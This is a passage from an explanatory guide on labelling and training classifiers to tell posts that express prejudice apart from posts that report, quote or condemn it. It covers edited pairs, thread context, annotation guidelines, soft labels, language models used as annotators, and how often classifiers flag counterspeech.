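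Pairs work because, in a word-weight model, the words that a hostile post shares with its harmless twin cancel out when we compare their totals:

z(hostile) − z(harmless) = weights of words only in the hostile post − weights of words only in the harmless post

The model can get both posts right only by learning from the words that differ, so it matters which words the editors change. In Samory and colleagues' instructions, "women are usually not as smart as men" could become "women are usually as smart as men". This edit changes the claim but not the author's stance towards it, so it doesn't teach the model to recognise posts that report or condemn sexism. Training on the edited posts may even have made the model more likely to misclassify posts that criticise sexism, since the weight of the word "sexist" as a sign of sexism rose from 3.83 to 4.57 afterwards.

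To teach stance, editors should keep the hostile claim and change what surrounds it, as in these invented pairs.

| What changes | Expresses prejudice | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A rejecting judgement | Women are too emotional to run a company. | It is sexist to say women are too emotional to run a company. |
| The final word | My uncle says women are too emotional to run a company, and he's right. | My uncle says women are too emotional to run a company, and he's wrong. |
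| Who is speaking | I keep telling my boss women are too emotional to run a company. | My boss keeps telling me women are too emotional to run a company. |

The last two pairs are essential, because if reporting verbs appear only in harmless posts, a classifier will learn to label any post that contains one as harmless. The two versions in the last pair also contain almost the same words, so a model must take account of word order, not just count single words, to tell them apart.

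### Posts written to fool a model

*Learning from the Worst* goes further and has people write new posts. Its researchers trained a model on 468,928 posts from eleven existing datasets, then asked trained annotators to write posts that it would misclassify. The annotators could see the model's answer immediately and try again. After each of four rounds, the researchers added the latest posts to the training data and trained a new model. From the second round on, half the posts were versions of others, edited just enough to reverse the label.

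Twenty annotators produced 41,255 posts this way, including about 15,000 edited ones, and 54% of the total were hateful. The first model misclassified 54.7% of their posts and the last one 27.7%, even though the annotators had become better at writing posts that fool a model.

Quoting or commenting on hate was one of the usual ways to turn a hateful post into a harmless one. Annotators wrote the counterspeech in the second round, with instructions to write it both as members of the targeted group and as outsiders. The dataset's harmless posts have no finer labels, so they would have to be labelled again to find out how many of them quote hate, or how much the models improved on those.

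The method led some annotators to write dozens of sentences that differed only in the name of the group. These were easy for a model to learn, and the researchers banned the practice. Other annotators, trying to use the trick they had been assigned, wrote posts that nobody would really write. A model also performed substantially worse on posts by annotators who had written none of its training data, so it had partly learned to recognise who was writing. The researchers therefore took about half of each test set from such annotators.

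After the first round, the retrained model caught more abuse but also misclassified more harmless posts, which was the most worrying side effect for victims and critics. In a separate set of constructed tests, it recognised 91% of hateful posts but only 67% of harmless ones. The extra errors may have arisen because 65% of the first round's posts were hateful. Later rounds had equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, and the final model got 93% of the harmless tests right.

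Such a project is also expensive. The annotators earned £16 an hour and worked over four months, and two experts supervised them. Builders with less money could ask a smaller team to read real reports, condemnations and approving quotations, then write only those kinds of post. The invented posts should only supplement collected ones, because writers are unlikely to think of posts such as "ok boss, great chat".

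### What surrounds a post

An annotator who sees only "Women are too emotional to run a company" has to label it as the author's own claim, but more context could change that label.

| Context | What the annotator finds there | What the author is probably doing |
|---|---|---|
| Parent post | "What did your boss say about the promotion?" | Reporting the remark |
| Earlier in the thread | The same author's "Things my boss has told me this year:" | Reporting or mocking it |
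| Linked headline | "Chairman resigns over comments about women" | Quoting the news |
| Image | The boss's email, with the sentence circled in red | Reporting or condemning it |
| Author | An account that collects executives' sexist remarks | Exposing it |

*The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* reviews 42 papers that present abuse datasets, and only 15 of them gave annotators any context.

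### How often context changes the label

To measure the effect of context, Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave 250 random Wikipedia comments to two groups of workers, only one of which saw the parent comment and the discussion's title. The majority label differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. With context, nine labels changed from non-toxic to toxic and four from toxic to non-toxic.

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, repeated the comparison on 10,000 online comments and found almost the same rate, with 5.3% of labels changing. This time context lowered perceived toxicity more often than it raised it. The share of annotators who objected fell for 24% of comments and rose for 10%. Some of that difference may come from the study's design, because ten people judged each comment without context and only five judged it with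 context, and a group of ten is more likely to include one person who objects.

*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) reports a much larger effect in 8,018 tweets from Twitter threads. Workers called 18% of the tweets abusive when they saw them alone and 10% when they also saw the earlier tweets. Swearing explains much of the change. The link between profanity and the "abusive" label fell from 0.77 to 0.39, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, once workers could see that, for example, two friends were joking. Context removed more of the abusive labels in longer threads, from 42% where there was one earlier tweet to 56% where there were six or more.

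The largest effect is in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, where 38.3% of judgements on 6,846 Reddit comments changed when annotators could read the parent comment. Different people labelled the comments in each condition, so ordinary disagreement accounts for some of this. Annotators who had read the parent labelled 1,622 comments as counterspeech. Those who hadn't read it labelled only 26% of these as counterspeech, 55% as neutral and 19% as hate. (The paper's discussion describes the changes in the opposite direction, but its percentages add up to 100 only when read this way.) Labelling without the parent comments would therefore have put about 300 counterspeech comments in the hateful class.

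These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they sampled different kinds of post. Most random comments are harmless with or without context, but a search for hate words finds arguments, in which people reply to each other with insults, sarcasm and half-sentences. Whether context leads annotators to label more or fewer posts toxic probably depends on the sample too. Hardly any of the Wikipedia comments looked toxic alone, so there were few false alarms to correct, while the tweets Menini and colleagues used contained plenty of friendly swearing.

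### Whether context helps classifiers

Results are mixed on whether context helps classifiers as much as it helps people. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of giving models the parent comment and found no consistent improvement. But their test was not very sensitive, because each test set had only about 30 toxic comments. If one label in twenty depends on context, very few of those 30 would have shown a benefit.

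Xenos and colleagues ran Perspective, a toxicity scorer, on 10,000 comments with and without the parent comment. Adding the parent made no visible difference across the full set, but it reduced Perspective's error on comments where context had moved the annotators' rating by at least 20 percentage points.

In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, adding the parent comment to the classifier's input raised weighted-average F1 from 0.58 to 0.61, and F1 for counterspeech from 0.38 to 0.44. Adding the discussion's title as well didn't help. The best model, trained with extra data, reached a weighted-average F1 of 0.64 but still made errors on negation and rhetorical questions, both common in condemnations.

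In Menini and colleagues' study, adding context changed the labels as well as the classifier's input, so their seemingly opposite result doesn't show that context harmed the classifier. Their best classifier had a macro F1 of 0.89 when it and the annotators saw only the tweet, and about 0.77 when both saw the thread. The tweet-only task was easier, since a classifier could do well by spotting swear words. A fair comparison would have tested both classifiers on the labels from annotators who had read the thread.

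More recent work doesn't settle whether context improves classification. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, labelled 7,388 English and Danish replies for hate, constructive speech and agreement with the parent post. Their best model had an average F1 of 82% with the parent and 81.6% without it. The gain on agreement could be larger than the average gain, since agreement ought to depend most on the parent. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists earlier experiments in which article titles, usernames or previous comments raised F1 by two to six points, but notes that adding context indiscriminately often did nothing or made models worse.

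| Study | Posts | Labels that changed with context | Classifier's gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2020 | Random Wikipedia comments | 5.2% | Not consistent |
| Xenos and colleagues, 2021 | Random online comments | 5.3% | Only on context-sensitive comments |
| Menini and colleagues, 2021 | Tweets in threads | At least 8% | Not tested on the same labels |
| *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, 2022 | Reddit comments found through hate words | 38.3% | F1 up from 0.58 to 0.61 |
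| Dencker and colleagues, 2026 | Mostly political tweets | Not tested | F1 up from 81.6% to 82% |

A rough calculation reconciles most of these results. In the Reddit study, adding the parent comment raised accuracy from 59% to 62%. If all of that gain came from the 38.3% of comments whose labels depended on context, accuracy on those comments rose by 3 / 0.383, or about 8 points. The same improvement on the Wikipedia comments, where 5.2% of labels depended on context, would raise overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, too little to notice. Context can therefore matter a lot for critics and victims even when it barely changes a classifier's overall score.

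### Getting annotators to read the context

Annotators may not read the context they are shown. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues displayed more of the preceding comments, workers tended to ignore them all. The researchers went back to showing only the parent comment and the title, and asked whether the parent was more toxic than the reply, less toxic or equally toxic, a question workers couldn't answer without reading the parent. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, workers first saw the parent alone and had to wait a few seconds before they could reveal the reply.

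Dencker and colleagues' question about agreement might serve the same purpose and also record useful information. The reply "Exactly" endorses prejudice when it answers a sexist post and rejects it when it answers a condemnation of sexism, so an annotator who has marked the reply "agree" has little left to decide about its stance.

Dataset builders should save a post's context when they collect the post, because it may soon disappear. When Menini and colleagues revisited a dataset published in 2018, they could retrieve only 38% of its abusive tweets and 55% of the others. Deleted tweets also left gaps in threads, and a reply condemning a deleted tweet may look like an unprovoked insult.

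Builders should be more careful about showing annotators details about the author. These details can show that a slur is reclaimed, as Kurrek and colleagues found, but they intrude on people's privacy and encourage annotators to judge the person instead of the post. For most posts, the parent post is enough context. Builders can reserve the author's history for posts, including those with slurs, that are still unclear after the annotator has read the thread.

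### When annotators see more than the classifier

Many classifiers receive only the text of a post, even when the annotators read the whole thread. Suppose 100 posts consist of the bare claim about women and companies, and annotators who read the threads label 60 as expressing prejudice and 40 as reports. The classifier learns a single score of 0.6 for these identical posts, as it would if merged datasets disagreed about them. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags all 100, including the 40 reports. A larger model or more data of the same kind can't change that.

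Annotators should see the thread a post came from, even if the classifier won't. Suppose 100 posts all look prejudiced on their own, but their threads show that 40 of them are reporting prejudice. If annotators see the threads, the classifier will learn a score near 0.6 for such posts, and the operator can treat them as doubtful and have a person open the thread before removing one. If annotators don't see the threads, they will label all 100 posts as prejudiced and the classifier will learn a score near 1. It will then wrongly flag the 40 reports, and a test on similar labels won't reveal the errors. For the score to be accurate, the training data must also contain reports and expressions of prejudice in roughly the proportions found on the platform. Selecting posts by searching for hate words distorts those proportions, and so does adding edited pairs.

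The reverse mismatch occurs when a classifier trained on labels made without context is later given the parent post. Xenos and colleagues' experiment with Perspective had this mismatch, and Perspective's error grew as comments became more dependent on context, even when it received the parent. In one of their examples, a commenter complains that immigrants destroyed the environment in their own country and are coming to do the same here. The reply asks whether the commenter is revealing "innate bigotry and racism". Of the annotators who saw only the reply, 70% called it toxic, but none of those who saw both comments did. A classifier trained on the first group's labels learns to flag the criticism, and adding the parent post to its input later won't necessarily correct that.

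Giving both annotators and the classifier the parent post is best where the operator can do it, provided that the training data contain enough posts that depend on the parent. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to find such posts and used it to pick 250 from about two million comments. The selection contained clearly more context-sensitive posts than a random sample of 250. The researchers also asked annotators whether the parent had helped. Builders who record that answer for every post can later check how a text-only classifier handles the posts that depend on context, which it is least likely to get right.

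## Writing the instructions and handling disagreement

Suppose an annotator who has read the thread must answer "Is this text hateful or rude?" for the post "I asked about the promotion and my boss told me women are too emotional to run a company." The annotator could reasonably answer "yes" because the text contains the boss's hateful claim, or "no" because the woman who wrote it isn't being hateful or rude to anyone. The question doesn't specify whether to judge the words, the boss or the woman. Including "or rude" adds to the problem, because a post calling the boss a pig is rude without expressing prejudice.

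If the instructions don't say how to label quotations, careful annotators will each choose their own rule, usually without telling anyone. If four out of six count quoted prejudice as hateful, a post that quotes it in order to condemn it gets the majority label "hateful". The classifier's builders will think the annotators disagreed about the post, when in fact they interpreted the labelling question differently.

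### One rule or many opinions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of running an annotation project. In descriptive annotation, people give their own opinions, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, people apply one written rule whether or not they agree with it. Either can be useful, but a platform needs prescriptive labels because its classifier must apply its policy consistently. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the same advice. A vague question such as "Is this text hateful or rude?" doesn't produce a proper survey or get annotators to apply a rule consistently.

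To compare the two approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the UK to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All the groups labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. These tweets were unusually difficult, because the researchers chose ones on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, with a majority for "hateful" on half of them.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
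|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

An agreement of 73.9% sounds respectable, but kappa allows for how often people would agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

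The published figures imply that chance agreement in the first group was about 67%, because one of the two answers was much more common than the other. The annotators therefore closed only about a fifth of the gap between chance and perfect agreement, compared with nearly four-fifths when the guidelines were detailed.

The last two groups answered the same question, so the improvement came from the detailed guidelines and not from asking about "criteria". The short definition was that hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. It did no better than asking for opinions, and workers in both groups disagreed among themselves about much the same posts. Adding a sentence of definition to a vague question probably helps very little.

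The experiment measured agreement, which doesn't show that the labels were right, and it didn't examine quotations separately. Annotators told to mark every slur as hateful could reach a very high kappa while mislabelling every post in which a victim repeats one. Detailed guidelines prevent this error only if they explain how to label posts that report prejudice.

### How readers treat accounts of racism

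Without guidance, readers may be quick to flag posts that report prejudice. In a Stanford doctoral thesis, *Won't you be my neighbor?*, Lee (2023) compared posts from a neighbourhood social network about experiencing racial discrimination with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race. Both algorithms and people censored the accounts of racism more.

The comparison is a good one because a complaint about a neighbour's loud music is unpleasant too, so unpleasantness alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Readers may have objected instead to slurs repeated in the posts, to accusations against neighbours, or to the discussion of race itself. Each objection would call for different instructions. For example, a rule about quoted slurs won't persuade someone who thinks race is an unsuitable subject for a neighbourhood forum.

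The later journal version of this research covered five widely used moderation algorithms, including the latest large language models at the time. All five disproportionately flagged people's accounts of racism as toxic. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who merely saw such a post suppressed felt worse about the community and their own place in it.

Lee proposed an empathy exercise as a remedy, while the journal version tested reworded guidelines. The new wording made people across the political spectrum less likely to silence accounts of racism. This is encouraging for dataset builders, since rewriting instructions costs much less than replacing annotators. But the setting was an American neighbourhood network, where users may know the people being accused, and paid annotators might respond differently. A reminder to be considerate towards people describing racism could also make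 annotators lenient towards people expressing it, so anyone who borrows the idea should test the wording on both kinds of post.

### Six questions for annotators

Instead of asking whether a post is hateful, builders can ask about its parts, in this order:

1. Does the post contain or repeat hostile content about a group, whoever it comes from? If not, stop here.
2. Who is the source of that content: the author, somebody else, or unclear?
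3. What is the author's stance towards it: endorsing, neutral, rejecting or unclear?
4. Which words in the post, or which part of its context, show that stance? Copy them. If you find no evidence, change your previous answer to "unclear".
5. Does the author add any hostility of their own? If so, is it towards a group or an individual, and which one?
6. Was there enough context to answer? If not, what was missing?

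A simple program can then combine the answers into a label. It labels a post as expressing prejudice if the author endorses the hostile content or adds hostility towards a group. It labels other posts "unclear" if the stance is unclear or the context is insufficient, and harmless otherwise. For a classifier that covers only sexism, the program can ignore hostility aimed at another group, as recorded in question 5.

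With separate questions, annotators never have to decide whether to call a victim's post hateful, a decision that leads to errors when there is only one question. The separate answers also remain usable if the policy changes. If a platform decides to remove quotations posted without comment, as some rules allow, the operator can change how the program treats "unclear" without paying anyone to read the posts again.

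Question 4 makes annotators look beyond the hostile sentence and discourages them from inferring a stance from the author's name or photograph. It also gives a supervisor something to check. The evidence for a plain assertion is the assertion itself, while the evidence for a neutral report is the phrase that presents the remark as something that happened, such as "my boss told me".

Here are the answers for six invented posts. All six repeat a hostile claim about women, so question 1 is always "yes".

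| Post | Source | Stance | Evidence | Hostility added? | Enough context? | Expresses prejudice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Women are too emotional to run a company." (Our chairman, Tuesday) | Chairman | Unclear | None | No | No; a caption or earlier message might help | Unclear |
| I asked about the promotion and my boss told me women are too emotional to run a company. | Boss | Neutral | "my boss told me" | No | Yes | No |
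| My uncle says "women are too emotional to run a company", and he's right. | Uncle | Endorsing | "he's right" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes, women are far too emotional to run a company. Ask the chairman, once he's finished throwing staplers. | Chairman, apparently | Rejecting | "once he's finished throwing staplers" | No | Yes | No |
| My boss says women are too emotional to run a company. What a pig. | Boss | Rejecting | "What a pig" | Yes, towards the boss | Yes | No |
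| Apparently you can't say women are too emotional to run a company any more. | Unclear | Unclear | None that settles it | No | No; the author's other messages might help | Unclear |

The first two posts show why guidelines need to separate a bare quotation from a neutral report. The first author gives only a quotation and a name, which is also how people post sayings they admire. The woman in the second post says in a sentence of her own that her boss made the remark. Unless the guidelines explain this difference, some annotators will label both posts neutral and others will label both unclear.

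The ironic condemnation will be harder to label correctly. Annotators who stop after its first sentence will think the author agrees with the claim, and those who read on still have to notice that a man throwing staplers is being emotional. Having annotators copy out the evidence should help, but some will still miss the irony.

The insult in the fifth post might break a rule against harassment, but the author is insulting one man for what he said, so the post doesn't express prejudice. The last post is ambiguous because it may come from a man who believes the claim and resents being unable to repeat it, or from a woman mocking men who complain like that.

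Answering six questions takes longer than answering one, but most posts don't need all six. In the French corpus of Chiril and colleagues, 66% of the tweets had no sexist content, so an annotator would have stopped after the first question on those tweets. The share would be far higher in a random sample.

These questions are a proposal, and builders should pilot them before labelling thousands of posts. They could copy Röttger and colleagues' design by randomly splitting annotators into two groups that label the same posts, one using the single question and the other using the six questions. The posts should include plenty of reports, condemnations and approving quotations. Besides measuring agreement, builders should compare each group's labels with those of people who have studied the threads closely, and count the mistakes for each kind of post.

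### What six votes can hide

Annotators will disagree about some posts even when the instructions are good. Suppose six annotators label posts with EXIST's classes for memes: "direct", "judgemental" and "not sexist". According to Plaza and colleagues, a class needs more than three votes to become the hard yes-or-no label, and more than two to become the hard label for intention. EXIST removes posts without a majority class when it evaluates hard labels. The soft label gives each class its share of the votes.

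| Votes: direct, judgemental, not sexist | Yes-or-no hard label | Hard label for intention | Soft label, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 6, 0 | Sexist | Judgemental | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2, 4, 0 | Sexist | Judgemental | 0.33, 0.67, 0 |
| 3, 3, 0 | Sexist | Tie: both classes pass | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | Sexist | None; post removed | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 2, 1, 3 | None; post removed | Not sexist | 0.33, 0.17, 0.50 |

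The 3–3 split is the most awkward for moderators. Three annotators think the author is sexist and three think the author is condemning sexism, but all six votes count as "sexist" in the yes-or-no task. The label looks unanimous even though the annotators disagreed on the question that determines whether the post should be removed. The intention label shows the tie, but someone still has to decide how to handle it.

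When four annotators vote "judgemental" and two vote "direct", the hard label for intention records only "judgemental". A classifier's training data then doesn't show that this condemnation is harder to recognise than one with six "judgemental" votes. The soft label keeps the split and lets the operator treat a one-in-three chance of sexism differently from a certainty.

Discarding posts without a majority makes a test easier because it removes many of the posts that people found most difficult. EXIST's 2024 collection has 4,044 training memes, which the 2026 edition seems to have reused, and Munisamy and colleagues counted only 3,149 with an agreed intention. If it is the same set, about 22% of the memes had no agreed intention. A related problem affects the remaining posts, since standard metrics assume that each post has a single true label. The Stanford Daily's *‘People will always disagree’*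 (2021) reports that Stanford researchers found these metrics "dramatically overstate" how well hate-detection models perform.

Soft labels have their own weakness, which is that six votes make a very small survey. Imagine a post that exactly half of all suitable annotators would call direct and half judgemental. The chance that six of them, picked at random, split 3–3 is:

20 × (1/2)⁶ = 20/64 = 31%

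In the other 69% of cases, the post gets a majority label that depends only on which six people happened to be working. To estimate the true split to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, builders would need about 96 people per post. That is impractical for a large dataset, but they could do it for a few dozen posts that represent the most common difficulties. The soft labels on all other posts are rough estimates, since a single vote can move one from 0.33 to 0.50.

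### A different reading or an unclear rule

A soft label of 0.5 also doesn't show why people disagreed. Six annotators may all understand the bare quotation from the chairman the same way, as a quotation without comment, and still split 3–3 because the guidelines don't cover such posts. That split isn't worth keeping. The builders should add a rule and have people label the bare quotations again.

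Annotators who understand the rule can still disagree about a post such as "Apparently you can't say women are too emotional to run a company any more", because some read it as written by a resentful man and others as a woman mocking him. More detailed instructions could force them to agree, for instance by making every such post "endorsing", but that would only hide a real ambiguity that the platform's users will also encounter.

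Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in prescriptive annotation as a problem to fix, since it means that annotators have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. This is a good working assumption, because in their experiment pairs of annotators disagreed 26% of the time when giving their opinions but only 6% of the time with full guidelines, even on tweets chosen for being divisive. Some of the remaining disagreement may have come from carelessness, and some from tweets that careful annotators read differently.

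The answers to question 4 help tell these cases apart. If annotators copied the same words but drew opposite conclusions about the author, they probably read the post differently. If they agree on the source and the evidence but not on the label, the rule is probably unclear. An unclear rule also tends to cause disagreement across a whole kind of post, such as bare quotations. If one annotator disagrees with everyone else on all kinds of post, that person may need more training, but builders should read some of the disputed posts first in case the others missed irony that this annotator recognised.

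The most direct way to check whether a rule's wording caused a disagreement is to rewrite the rule and give the disputed posts to annotators who haven't seen them. If the new annotators agree, the old wording was probably the cause. If they still disagree, the builders should keep the soft labels and count those posts separately in tests. Asking the original annotators to discuss a post until they agree is quicker, but they may defer to the most confident person.

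### Who the annotators are

Written instructions can't remove every effect of who the annotators are. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier findings that annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely to rate random comments as toxic. Instructions that drew attention to dialect reduced the racial bias but didn't eliminate it.

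*Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) examines how the demand for moderation differs by gender, race and sexual orientation, using evaluations by 16,221 people in the United States and a simulation of what happens when different groups supply the judgements. The simulation is meant to test the general principle that differences in people's standards for removal affect what stays online, whatever algorithm is added afterwards. If it holds, builders can't expect a better classifier to correct for a narrow group of annotators. The simulation doesn't copy any platform's system, because platforms rarely disclose who their moderators are or how much each judgement counts.

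Most of this evidence concerns how toxic people find a post, and it doesn't apply directly to judging an author's stance. A woman who has often heard that women are too emotional might be more upset to see the claim repeated and rate the post as more toxic, which would make her more likely to flag a victim's post. She might also recognise more quickly that the author is complaining about the claim, which would make her less likely to flag it. Six separate questions let her record both that the claim is hostile and that the author rejects it, so she doesn't have to combine the two reactions in a single answer.

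Knowledge of the group matters more for in-jokes and reclaimed slurs, but even well-informed annotators may need the kind of context Kurrek and colleagues used to correct their labels. Builders should still recruit some annotators from the groups the posts discuss and involve them in writing the guidelines, because one correction to the guidelines can affect thousands of labels.

For the TikTok videos, EXIST's organisers replaced crowd workers with eight trained students, in four pairs of one man and one woman, and assigned 1,000 videos to each pair. This balances the sexes on every video, but it doesn't show what men or women in general would think. If only one pair saw each video, a soft label could have only three values for any class (0, 0.5 and 1), and an unusual annotator would affect the labels on 1,000 videos.

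Annotator training should concentrate on the posts that annotators are likely to get wrong. The practice posts should include pairs that differ only in a closing comment, such as "and he's right" and "and he's wrong", along with unemotional accounts by victims and jokes without quotation marks. Trainers should explain why an answer was wrong. The test before the real work begins should use new posts, or annotators may pass by remembering the old ones.

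### Language models as annotators

The available evidence is against relying solely on a language model to label reports and condemnations of prejudice, though much of it concerns models that are now old. Some builders will want to skip human annotators because a model can answer six questions about a million posts for far less than people would charge.

Gligorić and colleagues gave OpenAI models a definition of use and mention and asked them to classify hateful posts and counterspeech written by experts. GPT-4, the best overall, wrongly classified 20% of the counterspeech as using hateful language, but only 4% of the hateful posts as mentioning it. GPT-3.5 Turbo misclassified 7% of the counterspeech and 20% of the hateful posts. The test was small, and the margin of error on GPT-4's 20% was nearly nine points.

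If a builder had used GPT-4 in this way to label 1,000 hateful posts and 1,000 pieces of counterspeech, it would have labelled about 956 of the hateful posts and 200 of the pieces of counterspeech as "use". Counterspeech would then have made up 17% of the positive class.

Real posts could be harder than the ones in the test. The longest run of words a reply shared with the post it answered averaged 3.4 words across all the pairs the researchers collected, including some about misinformation, while a woman who repeats her boss's claim about women and companies shares a run of eight. The replies also argued openly against the claims, while victims describing an experience often don't.

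Human annotators also make mistakes, but a majority vote can correct some of them. If six annotators each had a 20% chance of independently misreading a condemnation, a majority would misread it less than 2% of the time, and they would split evenly about 8% of the time. Running the same model six times helps much less, because a model that misclassifies a particular kind of condemnation will usually do so again. Annotators with the same background or the same bad guidelines can also share mistakes, so the advantage of using several people depends on choosing and training them well.

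Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Perspective, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication. The systems gave very inconsistent verdicts on identical hate speech, especially across demographic groups. A builder who picks one model as the annotator is therefore also picking a standard, perhaps without knowing what it is. Combining several models would mix their standards into a compromise that nobody wrote down. Untrained people answering a vague question create much the same problem. Detailed guidelines may reduce it for models, but that needs testing.

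The results from 2026 are better but uneven. A leading model passed Yadav and Bhardwaj's template test, while MiniMax's model recognised quotations but still counted the hateful phrases in them against the posts. This kind of error may be avoidable if the model answers only the questions about source and stance and a separate program combines the answers. A recognised quotation then can't be labelled "hateful" just because it contains a hateful phrase. The checklist method xList-Hate uses a similar idea.

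For now, a language model is safest as an extra annotator whose answers people check. Builders can have it answer the same six questions and quote the words that support its answer to question 4, and a program can confirm that those words appear in the post or thread. People should then label every post where the model's answers differ from a human annotator's or where it marks the stance as unclear.

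Reviewers should also label a random sample of the posts on which the model and the annotator agree, because both may have misunderstood a post in the same way. The sample needs enough posts that report prejudice, and enough that condemn it, for reviewers to count the errors on each type separately.

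## Training or prompting a classifier to make the distinction

A classifier trained on labels that separate posts expressing prejudice from posts that only report or condemn it may not learn that distinction. It learns whatever best predicts the labels, which may be a slur, the name of a group or a familiar hostile phrase. Engineers can change the training to discourage this or, with a language model, explain the distinction in the prompt, but most of these remedies also make the classifier miss some hate.

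### How a classifier comes to rely on words

Suppose 1,000 training posts contain the same slur. In 950 of them the author uses it as an insult, in the other 50 the author reports or condemns it, and every label is correct. Each time a word-weight model trains on a post, it changes the weight of every fragment in that post:

change in weight = η × (y − p)

Here y is 1 for a hateful post and 0 for a harmless one, p is the model's current score for the post, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The insults raise the slur's weight and the other posts lower it. If the model uses only the slur, its score settles at the share of these posts that are hateful, as it did with the merged datasets. That share is 0.95, so the model flags all 1,000 posts.

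The classifier is then right about 95% of these posts. To avoid flagging the other 50, it has to learn which words mark a report or condemnation, and people report and condemn slurs in many different ways. If "nobody should say" appears in three posts and "what a pig" in two, the model has too few examples of either phrase to learn a reliable weight for it. Better labels can't help, because the labels are already all correct. Group names can cause the same problem. If most of the training posts that mention Jews are antisemitic, the word "Jews" gets a positive weight, and a Jewish man's account of being abused in the street starts with a high prejudice score.

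Larger models can take account of word order and context, but they may still rely on words associated with hate. *xList-Hate* cites earlier findings that fine-tuned models, which are language models trained further on labelled posts, often concentrated on these words even when they didn't show whether a post expressed hate.

A classifier can get a high test score by relying on superficial cues. Yadav and Bhardwaj examined an existing set of 500 Hinglish comments in which coded placeholders replaced the slurs. A rule that flagged every comment containing a placeholder got every label right without any training. Simple classifiers still scored perfectly after Yadav and Bhardwaj neutralised the codes, because the misogynistic comments were about women and the harmless ones were mostly office talk and casual chat. When they tested the classifiers on sentence patterns absent from the training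 data, average macro F1 fell to between 0.66 and 0.93.

Yadav and Bhardwaj deleted the slurs from their own test sentences before training, but the best model still flagged 32% of the sentences that condemned a slur and missed 25% of those that used one. The two kinds of sentence share many words besides the slur.

### Flagged counterspeech in 2024

The fullest study of this error in language models is by Gligorić and colleagues, who used 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and replies opposing them. Some pairs concerned hate and others misinformation, mainly about Covid-19 vaccines. The researchers gave the models two tasks. The first was the test of use and mention in which GPT-4 misclassified 20% of the replies to hate. In the second, the models only had to classify a text as hateful or not, or as misinformation or not.

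On the second task, GPT-4 flagged 8.89% of the replies to hate as hateful. The table compares it with some of the other tools.

| Tool | Counterspeech flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, trained on the ToxiGen dataset | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa, trained on hate speech | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
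| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall, but all these models are now old and the test was small. The percentages fit a sample of 90 hateful statements and 90 replies to hate, in which GPT-4 would have wrongly flagged eight replies (8.89%, plus or minus five percentage points). The replies are probably easier to recognise than ordinary ones because experts wrote them.

Gligorić and colleagues expected that mistaking mention for use would lead models to flag counterspeech. Across hate and misinformation together, GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misread as use and 4.5% of those it had read correctly. But these figures mostly reflect the misinformation pairs. For hate alone the rates were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). An older model, GPT-3.5 Instruct, showed a much clearer link for hate, with rates of 53% and 10%.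 Even a clear link wouldn't prove that one error causes the other, since some replies may be hard to classify on both tasks.

The error rate also depended on which group the hate targeted. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Target of the hate | Counterspeech flagged | Hateful statements caught |
|---|---|---|
| Jews | 14.2% | 98.1% |
| Muslims | 6.8% | 85.5% |
| LGBT+ people | 6.8% | 80.5% |
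| Disabled people | 4.0% | 96.0% |
| Women | 2.4% | 85.7% |
| Migrants | 0.4% | 53.6% |

The model rarely flagged texts that defended migrants, but it missed nearly half the hate against them. It seems to have had a much lower threshold for calling a text about Jews hateful. The results for disabled people suggest that a model can catch nearly all the hate against a group without flagging so many of the texts that defend it. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern, flagging 12.2% of the counterspeech about Jews and 0.8% of the counterspeech about migrants.

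Quotation marks seemed to make errors more likely. GPT-4 flagged 28.6% of the replies to hate that contained them and 7.2% of the others, which is consistent with two of seven replies and six of 83. Two flagged posts are very weak evidence, although the misinformation pairs showed the same tendency (25% and 10%). Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people put quotation marks around especially severe language to distance themselves from it. If so, the quotation marks that make a slur less offensive to human readers may surround the words most likely to trigger a classifier.

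Models made fewer mistakes on the replies to misinformation when the author obviously disagreed, for instance by calling a claim "fake" or "misleading". This suggests that they may make more mistakes on posts in which victims report prejudice in neutral language.

### A prompt that explains the distinction

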